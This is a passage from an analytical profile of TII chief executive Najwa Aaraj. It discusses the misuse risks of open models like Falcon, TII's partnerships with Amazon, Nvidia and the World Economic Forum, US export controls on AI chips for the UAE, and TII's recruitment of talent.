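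People are already misusing open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access.

Defenders of openness reply that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could do anyway. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, co-author of a paper on the question in *Science*, discussed this approach with Tech Brew (2024). The British findings give the defenders some support. The agency said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen, and the resold access shows that keeping weights private does not stop misuse.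 But the agency also found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and open models contribute to the lower cost. CFG's *Beyond the binary* takes a middle position, recommending that advanced AI be kept open where society can manage the risks, with investment in monitoring misuse and responding to it.

The marginal-risk reply is strong for Falcon, though unflattering, because an attacker who can download a more capable Chinese model gains little from a seven-billion-parameter Falcon model. TII would therefore prevent very little harm by withholding it. The reply would be much weaker if TII achieved its ambition of building frontier models.

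Aaraj does not answer the objection in her interviews with Computer Weekly and Fast Company Middle East. The closest she comes is "encouraging responsible adoption", but encouragement has no effect on someone who intends to misuse a model. She may have gone further at AI for Good, a United Nations summit, where the organisers billed her and Hacid to explain how they were "mitigating the risks" of open models. The listing for that talk, *Open Source AI*, does not include her answer, which would have to come from the video.

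## What does she say about Western partners and about talent?

Aaraj thinks a country can own its technology without making all of it at home. "At the end, you cannot have everything in-house," she said on the AWS podcast in January 2025. A few months later she told Fast Company Middle East, "You can't operate in isolation."

She also said on the podcast that when one of TII's research centres lacks some expertise, it looks for a professor who has it and sets up a joint project. TII sets the research plan, and the partner supplies what is missing from it. TII had such arrangements with more than 100 universities in about 38 countries, "from the East to the West", and each centre had a board of outside advisers.

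The largest partnerships she has announced as chief executive are two with American companies that sell computing to TII and one with the World Economic Forum.

### Amazon and Nvidia

The Amazon agreement of 21 May 2025 is mainly a way to distribute Falcon. TII already offered several of its models through one of Amazon's services for developers. According to Amazon, the latest models would also be on Bedrock Marketplace, where customers pay for what they use and need no powerful hardware of their own. The third party to the agreement, an Abu Dhabi company called AI71 that sells AI products to businesses and governments, would develop products with Amazon and get Amazon-backed certificates for its executive training. TII and Amazon also agreed to do the privacy research that Aaraj stressed in her statement.

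She said in the same statement that the deal would help UAE technology in "a market dominated by a few legacy players". This is an odd thing to say in a joint announcement with Amazon, which most people would count among those players. The deal still makes sense for TII, because many developers already use Amazon's cloud and are more likely to try Falcon if they find it there.

The companies gave no dates for the joint research. A year later, TII sold OPAQUE the same kind of technology, but the sale doesn't show whether Amazon's researchers had contributed anything.

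The Nvidia agreement, announced on 22 September 2025, is closer to a research partnership. It set up a joint AI and robotics laboratory in Abu Dhabi, the first in the Middle East in Nvidia's network of AI Technology Centres. Aaraj described the arrangement in Reuters' *Nvidia and Abu Dhabi institute launch joint AI and robotics lab*. Talks had begun about a year earlier, and both sides would send teams and hire more people for the project. TII would also get to use Thor, an Nvidia chip that runs AI inside a robot. TII was already working on robotic arms, four-legged robots and humanoids that could use such a chip.

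In her formal statement, published in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute partners with NVIDIA*, she said the aim was robots "capable of reasoning, adapting, and acting in complex environments". The laboratory also works on language models, including Falcon, and the partners promised open-source projects.

TII is a customer here too. The Nvidia manager who signed runs its regional business with large organisations, and a global vice president of sales attended, along with the head of the technology centres. Aaraj told Reuters that TII had been training its language models on Nvidia's chips. (Amazon says that Falcon was trained on its infrastructure. Both can be true, since Amazon rents out Nvidia chips.)

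Fourteen months later, in November 2026, Hacid cited the laboratory as an example of successful cooperation. Al Bayan's report of his remarks describes what the laboratory was working on but names no robot, model or paper it had produced. The article paraphrases him, so he may have said more.

### The Davos centre

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation that holds the yearly meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, also runs a network called the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Its member centres, in countries including the United States, Germany, Saudi Arabia, Japan and India, work with governments and companies on how to introduce and regulate new technology. At Davos in January 2026, TII and the Forum added the Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies to the network, according to Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu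 Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’*.

The centre's listed fields are quantum computing, robotics, and propulsion and space systems, plus "related AI applications", so AI is not its main subject. Abu Dhabi's AI university has an agreement with the Forum for a separate centre.

TII and the Forum promised pilots, regulatory sandboxes and work on international policy. To take an invented example, the centre might run a pilot with delivery drones over one district for three months to see whether they work. If the law requires operators to keep every drone in sight, a regulatory sandbox would let the regulator lift that rule for the trial, under supervision and for a fixed time. The policy work would then turn the results into permanent rules, which other countries in the network could copy.

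Aaraj said the centre would turn research into "responsibly governed, scalable solutions". This fits her earlier comment on the AWS podcast that an institute can't deliver anything without technology, policies and governance, and people.

But TII has a conflict of interest, because it develops drones and robots and, through the centre, would help shape the rules for them. An independent regulator can manage this conflict by setting the sandbox's limits and publishing what went wrong. The announcement doesn't specify a regulator, first pilot, budget or opening date.

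### France, and Western laboratories

France appears in Aaraj's public record mostly as a place where she speaks and TII exhibits. TII showed defence start-ups there in 2026. When TECHMGZN asked her about global partnerships soon after her trip to Paris for the opening of the quantum year, she named Google AI Quantum, the University of Maryland and Freie Universität Berlin, but no French institution. Before she became chief executive, TII worked with LightOn, an AI company in Paris, on the first Falcon models.

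The three partners she named to TECHMGZN work with TII on quantum technology. In that interview, on the podcast and with Fast Company Middle East, she didn't mention any joint work on language models with a leading Western AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Nvidia, which does its own AI research, is the closest to such a partner. The North American universities in the Falcon Foundation's DNA project are using Falcon rather than helping to build it.

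This is hardly surprising, because the leading Western companies keep their best methods secret and have little to gain from sharing them with a competitor. But Nvidia and Amazon earn money from computing no matter who builds the model.

### Chips that need Washington's permission

Both American partnerships depend on the US government, which controls exports of advanced AI chips. When Aaraj signed with Nvidia, the UAE's access to the best of these chips was in doubt. The country had agreed in May 2025 to build one of the world's largest data centre hubs in Abu Dhabi with American technology. Four months later, Reuters reported that the deal was still not final because of security concerns about the UAE's close ties to China.

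In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for export controls, citing its military partnership with the United States and its commitment to stop sensitive technology from leaking. The change also removes restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). That could matter a good deal to TII's roboticists.

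However, the department did not free every buyer in the UAE. The rule itself, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced AI chips and then exempts certain recipients:

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
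| Eight US companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No |
| State-owned corporations, and contractors or grantees of government agencies | Yes, unless the department approves them by name |
| Other companies | Yes, unless the department approves them by name |

Neither TII nor its parent council is named on the list. As part of a government body, TII may count as a government agency and be able to import chips freely. It might instead count as a state-owned corporation or a grantee, and would then need a licence or an approval of its own, which the department has to decide on within 30 days of a request. If the department refused, TII could presumably still rent computing from Amazon, which can bring chips into the UAE without a licence. The 2025 agreement may therefore be worth more to TII than it seemed at the time.

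Another American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department says it is meant to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power abroad (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. They are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so the UAE is not among them.

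But the part about renting applies worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals around 760 H100s. A small Chinese start-up could rent less than that from a data centre in Abu Dhabi without triggering the rule, but a company training a large model would probably need more.

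This is awkward for Aaraj, who gives export controls as a reason for the UAE to own its technology. TII can run its existing Falcon models without anyone's permission, but it would need more chips to train much larger ones, and the US government decides who gets those chips. For example, under the terms for G42, both G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval.

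Her answer, as far as she gives one, is that working with others builds skill at home. On the podcast she said the point of collaborating was to draw on outside expertise "and then bring it to our roadmap". That skill would help if the United States cut TII off. Any computing TII rents from American companies would stop at once, but the chips in its own buildings would go on working for years, and its researchers would still know how to train a model. They could get more out of limited hardware, as they have with Falcon's small models, or move to another supplier's chips, although some of what they know is specific to Nvidia's software. Without new chips they would still fall behind, so local skill would give the UAE time, perhaps a few years, provided the skilled people stay.

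### Who has the skill?

TII recruits from all over the world. On the podcast in January 2025, Aaraj said it had 1,000 researchers from 84 countries, counting both their nationalities and where they had worked before. In mid-2025 it had about 1,200 staff of 83 nationalities, according to Fast Company Middle East. The two totals can't be used to measure growth, because the first covers researchers and the second covers all staff.

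She also values this variety for non-technical reasons. People from different places disagree about how much risk to take and whether to go for a quick result or a "moonshot", and she credits that mix for much of TII's success. But researchers who moved to Abu Dhabi for work can also leave for jobs elsewhere.

The number of nationalities doesn't show how many of the staff are Emirati, and Aaraj doesn't give that figure in either interview. Hacid told the state news agency in November 2026 that the UAE combines international expertise with "real" research responsibilities for local talent, and that passing on knowledge means enabling researchers to lead their own work in the long run. Whether they come to lead their own work is the right test, but Al Bayan's report of his remarks includes no numbers. It would be most useful to know what share of TII's projects Emiratis lead and whether that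 share is rising, since a simple headcount could include many people in finance and personnel.

Nationality is an imperfect measure, though. Aaraj, who came from abroad, told Inc. Arabia that the UAE is now her home and the country where she has lived longest. Researchers who settle there as she did add to the country's skills, as do those who leave TII for another employer in Abu Dhabi. Aaraj told Fast Company Middle East that foreign AI, chip and security companies were increasingly setting up engineering teams in the UAE, so there are more such employers than before.

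Women made up 25 to 30% of TII's research staff in mid-2025, which Aaraj called "a very, very high number". But she says women are 40 to 50% of the younger workforce and of university science and engineering students in the UAE, so their share at TII is lower than in the local pool it could recruit from. Part of the gap may come from hiring experienced people from abroad, in fields with fewer women. Aaraj also points to family demands, which she says often weigh more on women as their careers advance. She rejects quotas and says the women in TII's leadership earned their positions.

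In this context she mentions NexTech, a programme run by TII's parent council. It offers promising graduates mentoring, postgraduate study and a clear career path, and is also open to men. She didn't say how many people had been through it or how many had stayed. In principle, it should do more for the country's research than the certificates in the Amazon agreement, because a doctorate can produce someone who builds AI, while the certificates are for executives, who mostly need to know how to use it.

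That difference matches her general preference for the long term. She told Fast Company Middle East that short-term technology is mostly engineering and "we don't focus on those at TII". In the same interview, though, she said research funding has to earn a return and that she hoped to show commercial results from all nine of TII's fields within the next year. She admitted that the balance is "not easy at all".

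She also complained to Inc. Arabia in September 2025 that many young engineers go into management because they won't wait to acquire practical knowledge. This is true well beyond the Gulf. "There is no shortcut to knowledge," she said. Her own career followed the order she recommends, with research first and management later.

It is good advice for anyone who wants to do research, but impatience is probably only part of the problem. In many organisations, engineers have to become managers to get better pay or more influence, so it's rational for them to do so early. An institute that wants to keep its engineers in technical work can promote them and raise their pay without making them managers.
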